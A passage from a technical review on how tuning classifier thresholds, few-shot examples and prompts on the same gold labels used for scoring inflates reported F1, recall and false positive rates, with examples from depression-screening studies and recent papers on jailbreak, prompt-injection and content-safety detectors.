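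Lipton and colleagues also show how badly the search can go wrong when unsafe items are rare. They consider a classifier whose scores carry no information, for which flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are unsafe. Flagging all 1,000 gives an F1 of 0.02, while flagging only the top-scoring item gives 0.18 if that item happens to be unsafe. Some stricter threshold beats flagging everything whenever at least one unsafe item is among the 90 highest-scoring items, which happens in about 61% of samples. The developer would then adopt that threshold because it scored better on the sample, even though its expected F1 is lower than that of flagging everything.

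Adding data reduces this problem only slowly. Lipton and colleagues calculate that, if *b* is the unsafe share, a threshold that flags a single item can still score best by luck until the sample exceeds about $(1-b)/b^2$ items. That is 9,900 items when 1% are unsafe, and about 250,000 at 0.2%, the share that Chu and colleagues found in their chatbot prompts. Lipton and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with a million items each for several values of *b*, and when *b* was low, the best-scoring threshold still tended to flag only a small fraction of the items. They argue that the problem extends beyond worthless classifiers, but demonstrate it only for those. Luck has less effect on the choice of threshold for a useful classifier, because it correctly ranks many unsafe items near the top of the list.

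F1 can be inflated even when precision or recall is not. The proof that the score at the chosen threshold is too high on average applies only to the metric the developer maximised. Precision and recall trade off as the threshold moves, so the best F1 may come from a strict threshold with high precision in one sample and from a lenient threshold with high recall in another. Averaged over many samples, precision or recall may be close to its value at the classifier's true best threshold, while F1 is still too high. A team therefore can't rule out an inflated F1 by checking that precision is just as high on new data.

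Choosing a threshold on the gold labels does not inflate the AUC, because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the items. A team that uses the labels only for that choice can therefore report the AUC from the same items. If the team also used the labels to choose between prompts, the AUC has selection bias, as it did in Roth's experiments.

### Recall at a fixed precision or false positive rate

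Teams often set the target based on how much time reviewers have instead. A team may decide that nine out of ten alerts must be genuine and look for the lowest threshold at which precision is still 0.90. As the threshold drops, precision rises with each unsafe item flagged and falls with each safe one, so it can cross 0.90 several times, and the team will pick the last crossing.

At the chosen threshold, precision in the sample is at least 0.90 because the team selected the threshold to meet that target, and the true precision is probably lower. Suppose a threshold flags 40 items in the sample and its true precision is 0.85. Its measured precision will be 0.90 or higher about 26% of the time. The team checks several such thresholds, so it has several chances to choose one that only appears to meet the target. If it does, it reports recall at a more lenient threshold than the target allows.

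With a limit on the false positive rate, the two classes play separate roles. If the team looks only at safe items to set the threshold, the unsafe items had no influence on it, and they give an unbiased estimate of recall at that threshold. All the optimism is in the false positive rate. When the team allows *m* false positives among *n* safe items and sets the threshold as low as it can, the apparent rate is *m/n* and the expected true rate is

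$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

| Safe items | False positives allowed | Apparent rate | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

A thousand safe items are plenty for setting a threshold with a false positive limit of 1%, but far too few for a limit of 0.1%, because the threshold then depends only on the two highest scores among them.

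The measured recall is accurate on average but the measured false positive rate is too low, so the two figures are misleading when reported together. Suppose safe and unsafe items have normally distributed scores with means of 0 and 2, and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with a true false positive rate of 1% catches 37% of unsafe items. A team that sets its threshold to allow one false positive among 100 safe items will measure a recall of about 44% on average. The classifier would catch about 44% of unsafe items in use, but its false positive rate would average about 2%, twice the 1% the team reported.

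Tong and colleagues used the same two distributions to simulate 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items, about half of them safe. They set the threshold on each data set so that the sample false positive rate was at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. With about 500 safe items, the true rate averages about 26/501, or 5.2%, so the average error is tiny and the failures come from ordinary sampling error. A team that only needs a rate near 5% could accept this, but a team that has promised to stay below 5% would fail about half the time. The failure rate was still about half when they used five-fold cross-validation, averaging the false positive rate over five parts of the data.

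### Measurements from medical testing

Medical researchers have studied this bias more closely than anyone else, because they often use the same patients to choose a diagnostic test's cut-off and to measure how well the test works. They usually choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using real patients' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in the pool was a score of 8 or higher, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

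They then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples from the pool at each of four sizes. For each sample they found the cut-off with the highest Youden index and compared the sample's sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off with the population values at a cut-off of 8. The table shows the average differences in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the two differences, which is the excess in the Youden index.

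| Participants | Average number with depression | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |

When Levis and colleagues applied the preset cut-off of 8 to the same samples, the bias disappeared. The average difference in sensitivity was −0.8 points at 100 participants, barely distinguishable from zero, and at most 0.2 points at the larger sizes. The average difference in specificity was at most 0.1 points at every size. Small samples still gave noisy estimates, but the errors averaged out.

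Nearly all the excess is in sensitivity. Levis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of participants with depression and to the shapes of the two score distributions, since most people without depression had low scores. In a sample of 100, reclassifying one person with depression changes sensitivity by about ten points, while reclassifying one person without it changes specificity by about one point. A cut-off can therefore gain a lot of apparent sensitivity from one or two lucky scores while losing little specificity.

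Some of the 6.4 points may be real, because a cut-off below 8 does catch more people. But a lower cut-off also gives more false alarms, and specificity did not fall to match. The sum of the two columns accounts for this trade-off and is still 7.0 points too high. That figure probably understates the optimism, because it is measured against the best cut-off in the population, and many of the samples produced a worse one.

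Many samples led to a poor choice of cut-off. In samples of 100 participants, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples yielded the right one, 8. In samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% yielded 8. Even the samples that yielded 8 overstated sensitivity on average, because a sample is more likely to yield the right cut-off when that cut-off happens to do well in it.

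Levis and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier study of a postnatal depression questionnaire. The study drew samples from 13,255 participants, and sensitivity was seven points too high in samples of 100 and one point too high in samples of 1,000.

Leeflang and colleagues published simulations in 2008, in which the true values were known exactly. A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 84% appeared to have about 90% for both in samples of 40, and 86% in samples of 200. Both figures were inflated, unlike in the depression study. At a given sample size, the shape of the score distributions made little difference.

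Yuan, Li and Wu (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point*, simulated a weak test with a true Youden index of 0.2. Across 1,000 runs, trying every cut-off on the sample and keeping the highest index overstated the true value by 40% on average with 50 items in each class, 27% with 100 and 18% with 200. Each doubling of the data removed about a third of the excess. With 200 items in total, the excess was 27% when the classes were equal and 33% when either class had only 50.

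Yuan and colleagues also estimated the index by fitting smooth curves to the scores, which prevents one or two items from creating a gap where the cut-off would fall. With 50 items per class, their own method reduced the excess from 40% to 4%. But the method assumes a particular relationship between the two classes' distributions, and they gave it the correct one. A team with a few hundred judge scores would have to guess. Leeflang and colleagues found that methods of this kind did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

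These sizes are only a rough guide for safety classifiers, because the researchers maximised the Youden index rather than F1, and a questionnaire has far fewer possible cut-offs than a judge that returns probabilities. But the mechanism is not specific to medicine, and it applies to a sample of ten unsafe conversations as it does to one of ten patients.

### Can a single number overfit?

A developer might reply that one number can't overfit. Unlike a neural network with billions of parameters, which can memorise its training set, a threshold only sets the cutoff in a list that the classifier has already sorted.

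The formal version of this defence uses VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of items to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. Thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any one item but can never flag the lower-scoring of two items and pass the other. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) uses this to show that choosing the threshold with the highest F-measure on a sample is consistent, meaning that the result approaches the true optimum as the sample grows.

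The argument is sound, and with many items of the rarer class the inflation in scores can be small enough to ignore. In the depression study, the Youden index was only 1.2 points too high in samples with about 100 cases. A team with 100 unsafe and 300 safe conversations might expect an error of a few points from choosing one threshold. That is smaller than its existing sampling error, since a recall of 0.80 on 100 unsafe conversations has a standard error of four points.

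A flat optimum also helps, depending on why it is flat. Muric and Minton found that their classifier for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 1. If a judge does the same, and only eight of 400 conversations score between 0.2 and 0.8, moving the threshold within that range changes at most eight verdicts. If three of the eight are unsafe, recall can vary by no more than three points, so choosing the best threshold in that range can raise the scores only slightly.

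F1 can be just as flat when many items score near the threshold, if lowering the threshold raises recall enough to offset the loss in precision. A poor choice of threshold then does little harm to the classifier, but the measured F1 still varies by chance from one threshold to the next, and the developer still reports the highest value. A team can check whether many items score near the threshold by counting how many verdicts change across the thresholds it would seriously consider.

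The defence fails when there are few unsafe items, because consistency is a property of very large samples. If a team has only ten unsafe items, moving one item's score across the threshold changes recall by ten percentage points.

Choosing several thresholds can inflate the scores more than choosing one. A classifier that scores harassment, self-harm and violence separately may need a threshold for each, and a team may want different thresholds for different languages. Suppose a team has 1,000 reviewed conversations, with 100 in each of ten languages and ten unsafe ones per language. If the scores behaved like those in the depression study, one shared threshold would overstate the Youden index by a little over one point. Ten separate thresholds, each chosen on one language's 100 conversations, would overstate it by about seven points in each language. The average over languages would also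 be about seven points too high, because the errors are in the same direction and don't cancel.

Separate thresholds for different languages are sometimes useful, because a judge may really give lower scores to unsafe text in a language it handles poorly. But the best threshold will vary between small samples even when there is no such difference. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the authors recommended their own cut-off for their population. Chance could easily produce such differences, since in the resampling results, samples of 100 people from one population gave cut-offs from 2 to 21.

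Rare categories can also distort the thresholds when the team reports macro F1, the plain average of each category's F1 score. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned subject headings from a set of 26,853 to medical articles. The classifier had almost no information about some rare headings, and in that case the way to maximise F1 is to flag nearly everything. The system predicted headings such as "Platypus" for more than a third of the test documents. The low scores on those headings barely affected the average, so the problem was not visible in the overall result. A safety team that tunes a threshold for each category should check how often the classifier flags each one, as well as the macro F1.

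Finally, developers rarely tune only the threshold. If a team writes ten prompts, finds the best threshold for each, and keeps the combination with the highest F1, it has chosen from ten lists of thresholds. A prompt can get the highest F1 because a threshold happens to fall in a favorable gap between its scores, as well as because its verdicts happen to match the labels. The one-parameter argument covers only the choice of a threshold for each prompt.

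## Safety evaluations that tuned and scored on the same labels

Several recent papers on safety classifiers report scores measured on the same labels used to set the threshold. Most of the papers disclose this, and some warn readers about it. The effect varies a lot, even within one paper. In one evaluation it probably changes a false positive rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point, but elsewhere in that paper it helps turn a loss to a competitor into a win.

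### F1 on 50 items and on 200

GuardNet is a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in a model's input). It averages the scores of three small neural networks. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested it on 50 items written by an LLM. F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5. They then tried other thresholds on the same 50 items, and F1 was 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65.

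They also tested GuardNet on 200 items from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark they had kept out of training and tuning, and report an F1 of 0.714. They call the difference of about 0.21 a generalisation gap.

The 0.714 also comes from a search. According to a footnote, it is the highest F1 found by trying thresholds on the 200 items, and it occurs at 0.80, not 0.65. At 0.80, the detector caught 85% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 0.714 if there are 100 of each. At the lower threshold of 0.65, both rates would be at least as high, which puts F1 between 0.60 and 0.71.

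| Items | Threshold | Source of the threshold | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 written by an LLM | 0.50 | default | 0.77 | 0.947 |
| 50 written by an LLM | 0.65 | best on these 50 | 0.92 | 0.947 |
| 200 from JBB-Behaviors | 0.65 | carried over | 0.60 to 0.71 (calculated) | 0.747 |
| 200 from JBB-Behaviors | 0.80 | best on these 200 | 0.714 | 0.747 |

The gap of 0.21 is therefore the difference between two figures that are both too high and come from different kinds of data. The AUC helps separate the causes because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, and it fell by 0.20. Some of that fall may come from another kind of selection, since the team compared about ten versions of GuardNet and several other network designs partly by their scores on the 50 items. But an AUC of 0.95 on 50 items has a standard error of only about 0.03, so picking a lucky version is unlikely to explain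 more than a small part of the fall.

Most of the fall probably comes from the change of data. JBB-Behaviors tests whether a detector recognises harmful content, and an earlier version of GuardNet was already weak at this, with an F1 of about 0.65 on one harmful-content data set compared with about 0.95 on its other sources. The rise in the false positive rate, from 10% on the 50 items at a threshold of 0.65 to at least 53% on JBB-Behaviors, also suggests this. To measure the optimism by itself, the team would need to score new items from the same LLM at the 0.65 threshold.

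The labels also differ. Those for the 50 items appear to come from what the team asked the LLM to write, not from human review. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels of JailbreakBench, the project behind JBB-Behaviors, as human-verified.

So the 0.92 shows little more than that some threshold separates those 50 items well. Neves and colleagues call the test a feasibility probe and warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set. The 0.714 is an upper bound on what their chosen threshold would have scored on JBB-Behaviors, and it is not much above the 0.667 that flagging all 200 items would score. The AUC of 0.747 is more informative for a prospective user.

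### A threshold fitted once and then frozen

Reusing labels does less damage when the threshold is only a step towards the main result. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can read a jailbreak spread over several messages and state the attacker's goal in one sentence. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored each answer's similarity to the known goal from 0 to 1. The team needed a threshold to turn these scores into "right" or "wrong".

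Two AI safety experts labelled 300 answers. The team tried 101 thresholds, from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and kept the one whose verdicts had the highest F1 against the experts' labels. That threshold was 0.66, with an F1 of 0.891, a precision of 0.824 and a recall of 0.970, all measured on the same 300 answers. The team then used it unchanged to score six models on 2,817 dialogues each.

The 0.891 is a resubstitution estimate of how well the judge agrees with the experts, meaning it was measured on the same labels used to choose the threshold. Going by the depression study, choosing one threshold on 300 labels probably inflates the score by about a point, which is less than the ordinary standard error of nearly two points. Kim and colleagues published the 300 labels with the judge's similarity scores, so anyone can choose a threshold on half of them and measure F1 on the other half.

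This optimism doesn't affect the models' accuracies, which run from 47.4% to 61.2%, because the team chose the threshold to match the experts, not to raise any model's score. The accuracies could still be too high, because the judge accepted 0.970/0.824 = 1.18 times as many of the 300 answers as the experts did. Maximising F1 allows this, since it doesn't require false positives and false negatives to balance. If the same ratio held across the benchmark, the best model's accuracy would be about 52% instead of 61%. The ratio may well differ, because the 300 answers were not a simple random sample and the judge may be more lenient with some models than others. But this possible error is much larger than the likely optimism in the F1.

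A lenient judge would also make the paper's error rates for confident answers too low. Among answers that a model gave with at least 90% confidence, between 14.9% and 47.7% were marked wrong, depending on the model. The 95% intervals, which extend about 1.8 points either side of each accuracy, do not account for uncertainty in the threshold.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the same judge scored every model at the same threshold. The finding that data sets differ in difficulty is also more reliable. Average accuracy was 24% on automatically generated attacks and 81% on attacks written by people, and a slightly misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

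### Thresholds set by a precision or false-alarm target

A company that penalises accounts automatically may care less about F1 than about catching as many risky accounts as it can while keeping nearly all its penalties correct. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for this purpose at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. It labels accounts as risky, borderline or benign. Their main metric is recall on risky accounts at 95% precision.

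The test set had 1,000 accounts, of which 596 were risky. Wu and colleagues used these accounts both to set a separate threshold for each model and each class and to measure recall. They compared SIRF, which had extra training on text about the platform's policies, with an otherwise identical model that lacked that training.

| Test set | Required precision | Recall without policy training | Recall of SIRF | Difference |
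|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accounts from live traffic | 90% | 83.4% | 84.7% | +1.3 |
| 1,000 accounts from live traffic | 95% | 56.2% | 71.3% | +15.1 |
| 4,638 accounts, balanced by type of risk | 90% or 95% | 78.1% | 79.5% | +1.4 |

The paper's headline result, the 15.1 points in the middle row, depends heavily on a small number of accounts. At 95% precision, the model without policy training catches 335 risky accounts with at most 17 wrong flags. At 90% precision, it catches 497 with at most 55. Between the two thresholds, it gains roughly four risky accounts for each extra wrong flag. If one wrongly flagged account above the stricter threshold had not been in the sample, the threshold could have dropped far enough to catch about nine more risky accounts, raising recall by 1.5 points.

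Errors in the labels matter for the same reason. The labels record what the platform had done about each account, and people checked only a random selection of them. A few benign accounts wrongly labelled as risky, or the reverse, could move the threshold a long way.

Wu and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "optimistic". They kept the thresholds fixed in every resample when computing the 95% interval for the difference (11.7 to 18.5 points), so, as they note, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in choosing them. They also applied the thresholds unchanged to the balanced set, where SIRF's precision was 95.7%. This is a weak check because about nine in ten accounts in that set are risky, compared with six in ten in the live sample, and every model had the same recall at 90% precision as at 95%. The precision target therefore didn't rule out any threshold, even a badly chosen one.

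The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The team trained several versions of the model on different parts of the extra text. Recall was between 64.6% and 71.3% for the four versions whose training text included policy material, including the full version, and 55.7% and 56.2% for the two trained without it. All six had thresholds fitted in the same way, so luck alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference. But the 71.3% doesn't estimate how much the company's live system catches, because that system uses much stricter cut-offs, set at extreme percentiles of the scores.

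The same practice can be almost harmless with more data and a flatter F1 curve. In *GATE AI*, a vendor's preprint about its own prompt-injection detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report testing the detector on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. They split the items into five parts and scored each part with a detector trained on the other four. Each time, they set aside 15% of the training items to choose the threshold with the highest F1.

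The five thresholds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. Goehausen and Sousa describe this as tight clustering, which overstates how close they are, but the thresholds hardly matter because F1 on the unseen parts stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Each threshold was chosen and scored on separate items, so threshold choice did not inflate these F1 figures.

The preprint is less clear about how the threshold was chosen for its headline result, an F1 of 97.4% with a false positive rate of 1.0%. Section 2.3 takes the median of the five thresholds, 0.50, as the standard operating point. According to section 2.6, the headline threshold comes from searching the predictions for the held-out parts for the highest F1 with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The abstract and the results section agree with that account, under which the same predictions would have been used to choose the threshold and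 to compute the score. But section 2.7 contradicts it, describing the headline threshold as chosen on the set-aside training items, without access to the rows it is scored on.

The answer makes little practical difference to the headline figure. The reported precision, recall and false positive rate imply about 3,300 harmless items, of which about 33 were false positives. Choosing one threshold on those items would make the expected true rate only about 0.03 percentage points higher than the measured rate, by the (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) formula. Near-duplicate prompts on both sides of the random split are a separate and possibly larger concern.

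The comparisons with competitors are more vulnerable because Goehausen and Sousa moved their detector's threshold on each data set until its false positive rate matched the one published for the competitor. They acknowledge that this uses the same rows twice and "slightly overstates" F1. The overstatement may be more than slight on a small benchmark such as BIPIA, which has 125 items. The detector's F1 on BIPIA was 80.2% at the headline threshold, compared with 88.0% for the best competitor, but rose to 91.9% when they chose a threshold to match a false positive rate of zero on those 125 items. If they set the threshold as low as they could without a false positive, the expected false positive rate on new harmless items would be above 1/126, or about 0.8%, and several times that if only a few dozen of the 125 are harmless.

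The results table introduces another selection effect. In the column that compares the detector with its best competitor, a matched result appears only if retuning raised the vendor's own score, as it did on three data sets. Leaving out the cases where a new threshold lowered the score would make the detector look better than it is, even if each matched figure were right on average.

Goehausen and Sousa use intervals to judge whether a difference between scores could be noise, but at least one set of their intervals is too narrow. Their detector had an F1 of 0.845 on a benchmark of 400 items, and a competitor had 0.809 on 380 items. They repeatedly drew 380 of the 400 items and reported an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 for their own score. That width is consistent with drawing without replacement, which makes the interval too narrow because any two draws share nearly all their items. Ordinary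 sampling error would give an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.88, which puts the competitor's score at the edge instead of well outside.

### Keeping 0.5 for every model

By contrast, a later paper by Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), including some of the people who built GuardNet, used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, although their software could tune one for each category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and scored every model on 6,361 items in seven categories of harm.

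They did not tune the thresholds because their development items were all harmful. With no harmless items, lowering a threshold can raise recall but cannot cause false alarms, so tuning would have pushed the thresholds down. The classifiers would then have blocked more harmless prompts in use. Keeping the tuning items separate from the test items would have prevented optimistic test scores, but the thresholds would still have been bad.

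With the threshold fixed, the small classifier with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 3.8% of 600 harmless prompts and caught 70.8% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% and caught 73.6%. Threshold choice did not make any of these figures look better than they should. The intervals for the two false positive rates overlap, and Cruz Filho and colleagues do not claim that their classifier is better overall.

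The team did use the gold labels for one decision, choosing which model to imitate. It compared several candidates on the gold benchmark and picked Llama Guard 3 because it had the highest average F1 and the lowest false positive rate. Its scores on that benchmark may therefore be slightly too high. The team produced the gold labels by translating other benchmarks' categories into its own seven, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how well the resulting labels agree with human judgement.

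A fixed threshold can also mislead. During training, the team gave extra weight to rare categories of harm. When they removed the weights from one small model, its average F1 fell from 0.422 to 0.251, and they concluded that the weights were the one decisive part of their method. But weighting a category also raises the scores the model gives it. If *w* is the weight, a score of 0.5 from a well-fitted weighted model corresponds to a score of

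$$\frac{1}{1+w}$$

from an unweighted one. Self-harm had about 1,300 examples in a corpus of 97,000, which under the team's rule gives a weight of about 8.6. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model is then like a threshold of about 0.10 on the unweighted model. So the unweighted model faced a much stricter test, and its false positive rate fell too, from 16.7% to 9.0%. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost F1. The experiment can't show how much, because it compares both models only at 0.5.

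### Whether to rank systems by their best F1

The main argument for giving every system in a ranking its best threshold is that a score of 0.5 means different things in different systems, so a ranking at 0.5 partly measures how each developer happened to scale the scores. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own metric, noting that rescaling a model's scores without changing their order can make them much better calibrated but leaves recall at a given precision unchanged. Rescaling also leaves the best F1 unchanged, though it can change F1 at 0.5 a great deal. If every system gets its best threshold on a large test set, each one gains only a little from luck.

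In its 2024 results for ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers, Google appears to have chosen thresholds using the same labels it used for scoring. It reported an "optimal F1", which usually means the highest F1 across all thresholds on the test items. That reading is likely but unconfirmed. If Google set the threshold on other data, the figure is an ordinary holdout result.

The objection is that no user could have chosen that threshold in advance. Someone following the developers' advice would have run GuardNet at 0.65 and learned that 0.80 was better for JBB-Behaviors only after labelling the 200 items. The best F1 does not reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold, which is part of using a classifier, and does not show that a good threshold for one source of text can be a poor one for another.

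Choosing a threshold on the test labels helps some systems more than others. Neves and colleagues ranked GuardNet against several general-purpose LLMs on JBB-Behaviors by maximum F1, but the LLMs gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so they had no threshold to choose. GuardNet scored 0.714, just ahead of the LLM Phi-3 at 0.692, and a lead of two points could easily come from having many thresholds to try. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, only 17.5% of GPT-5.4's scores were distinct values, compared with at least 66% for the other models, so it had fewer thresholds to choose from.

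The threshold search also has to cover the same range for every system. Flagging everything on JBB-Behaviors scores 0.667, so a complete search can never return less, but the GuardNet ranking gives 0.137 and 0.000 to two classifiers that output graded scores. Either the search stopped before it reached their low scores or it left these classifiers out. The classifier at 0.000 had an AUC of 0.600, so it ranked examples somewhat better than chance. Part of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, although Neves and colleagues treat the zero as a complete failure to generalise.

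An evaluator who only wants to compare how well systems rank items doesn't need a threshold. Tasawong and colleagues compared 20 models, including ShieldGemma, on safety prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Their main metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On general English prompts, the larger ShieldGemma model scored 86.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9. However, the area includes thresholds that no one would use, and it doesn't show how many false alarms a user should expect. It also requires graded scores, so the team had to convert answers such as "low" and "high" from some commercial services into numbers. They reported F1 and false positive rates in an appendix.

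On balance, the best F1 is a fair way to compare systems if the test set has hundreds of items in the rarer class, every system returns graded scores, and the evaluator searches the same range of thresholds for all of them. Even then, it is an upper bound, and the evaluator should label it as one. It doesn't show how well a classifier performs in use, and a narrow lead on 50 or 200 items isn't enough to show that one system is better. A ranking would be more useful if it also included each system's F1 at the threshold its developer had published beforehand. For GuardNet on JBB-Behaviors, that F1 would be between 0.60 and 0.71, but readers of the paper can't tell where in that range.

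## Prompt examples and prompt edits taken from the gold set

When an LLM judge has no threshold, its developers tune the prompt instead. Gold labels can influence the prompt in four ways. Leaving the affected items out of the score corrects for only some of the four.

| What the team does | What reaches the judge | Does leaving those items out repair the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a gold item in the prompt with its label | The answer to that item | Yes, if the team picked the item without looking at the judge's verdicts |
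| Prints a near-copy of a gold item | The answer to the item it resembles | Yes, if the team finds every near-copy |
| Compares sets of examples by their score on the gold items | A choice that partly fits chance features of the whole gold set | No |
| Rewrites the instructions after reading the judge's errors on gold items | Rules written to fit those errors | No, and it can push the score higher still |

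### Gold items printed in the prompt

Suppose a judge gets a share *a* of *n* test items right, and the team then prints *m* of those items in the prompt with their gold labels. If the judge now gets all *m* right and is as accurate as before on the rest, its accuracy becomes

$$\frac{(n-m)\,a+m}{n} = a+\frac{m}{n}(1-a)$$

With 20 of 200 items in the prompt, an accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.82. With five of 400, an accuracy of 0.85 rises by about 0.2 percentage points, a negligible amount. The formula also works for recall if *m* and *n* count only unsafe items. If the prompt included five of the 48 unsafe chatbot prompts that Chu and colleagues found, a recall of 0.80 would rise by about two points.

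Leaving the *m* items out of the score brings the expected accuracy back to *a* only if the team chose them without regard to the judge's answers. Engineers often pick items that the judge got wrong, since those seem to be where examples would help most. If all 20 examples are former errors, accuracy on the 200 items rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Leaving them out then gives 160/180, or 0.89, because the team has removed half of the judge's 40 errors from the test. New conversations will include hard cases at the usual rate, so the true accuracy may still be close to 0.80. Choosing items that divided the reviewers has a similar effect if the judge also tends to get those items wrong.

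### Near-copies and retrieved examples

A near-copy might be a reworded version of a gold item or an earlier turn of the same conversation. Its label usually fits the gold item too, so it reveals nearly as much as the item itself. A search for identical text won't find it. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by splitting their questions by topic. They put all questions written from the same article in the same set, so no test question was closely related to one used for tuning.

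Near-copies cause the most trouble when the judge's few-shot examples change with each text. In some systems, a program searches a pool of labelled items for those most similar to the new text and adds them to the prompt. If the pool includes the gold items, the closest match to each test item is the item itself, so the prompt contains the correct label for the text the judge has to label.

The formula applies with *m* = *n* even if each prompt contains only five examples, so accuracy goes to 1 if the judge always copies the label. If only half the gold items are in the pool, an accuracy of 0.80 rises to 0.90. Drawing five examples at random from 200 gold items puts a test item in its own prompt 2.5% of the time, which adds half a percentage point to accuracy. The program can avoid the problem by skipping the item under test when it searches, but it also has to skip that item's near-copies,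 which will be the next closest matches.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025), a post on the blog of the evaluation-software company Ragas, compared ways of choosing prompt examples for judge models on about 200 items with human-reviewed verdicts. It doesn't say whether the pool of examples included the test items. The scores suggest that test items were not retrieved as examples for their own prompts. Across nine models, retrieved examples gave an F1 only 0.4 points higher on average than random ones, and five models did worse with them. If every prompt had included the test item and its verdict, most of the models should have scored close to 100.

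The same post's results for automatic prompt optimisation are harder to interpret. A coding agent rewrote the prompt using reviewed samples, and F1 rose from 87.9 to 98.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 84.5 to 51.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The rise would be much weaker evidence that the prompt had improved if the agent had read the test items.

### Comparing sets of examples

A team with 40 labelled items in its few-shot pool can form 658,008 sets of five, ignoring order. If it scores ten of these sets on the gold items and keeps the best, the winning score is too high for the same reason as with ten equally good prompts. This happens even if no gold item appears in any prompt. Leaving items out afterwards doesn't help, because the team used every gold item to choose the winning set.

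Small tuning sets are a poor way to compare prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out items. The standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is nearly ten points, so a tie on that few items is little help in deciding which prompt is better.

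*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) covers 35 combinations of model and benchmark, with 9 to 13 prompts in each. The prompt chosen on a small slice of validation items beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on items that the search had never used. The median correlation between a prompt's score on the slice and its score on new items was 0.20. Noise in both scores lowers that correlation, so the slice scores probably track the prompts' true quality somewhat better than 0.20 suggests. Even so, the winner's full lead on the slice would usually not carry over to new items.

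### True few-shot learning

Researchers were arguing about uncounted labels in prompt design before LLM judges became common. In 2020 and 2021, papers reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that many of these papers had used far more labelled examples to choose the prompt, so a "five-example" result could depend on hundreds of uncounted labels.

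Perez and colleagues tested what happens without the extra labels. Their main task was recalling facts, such as a person's birthplace, for 41 kinds of relation, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. They gave five examples to each of nine models, from the smallest GPT-2 variants to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose a prompt using only those five examples, either by cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example from the other four, or by minimum description length, in which it predicts each example from the ones before it. They compared the results with a prompt picked at random and with the prompt that had the highest accuracy on held-out items.

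The prompts chosen using five examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. The chosen prompt also had about a 27% chance of being roughly 13% less accurate than the average one. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement for the models tested with more than five.

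Choosing training settings had similar problems. ADAPET, then a leading method for learning from 32 examples, averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks with the best settings. With settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0, which was below two older methods and slightly below the 73.9 for an average choice of settings.

The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably larger than the true benefit of good prompt selection. Perez and colleagues picked the best prompt by its accuracy on the same test items they then used to score it. Each accuracy came from 120 answers and had a standard error of about four points, so the best of a dozen prompts came first partly by luck. The models were also very different from current judges. They completed a sentence instead of applying a written policy, and some failed badly when the prompt was poorly worded.

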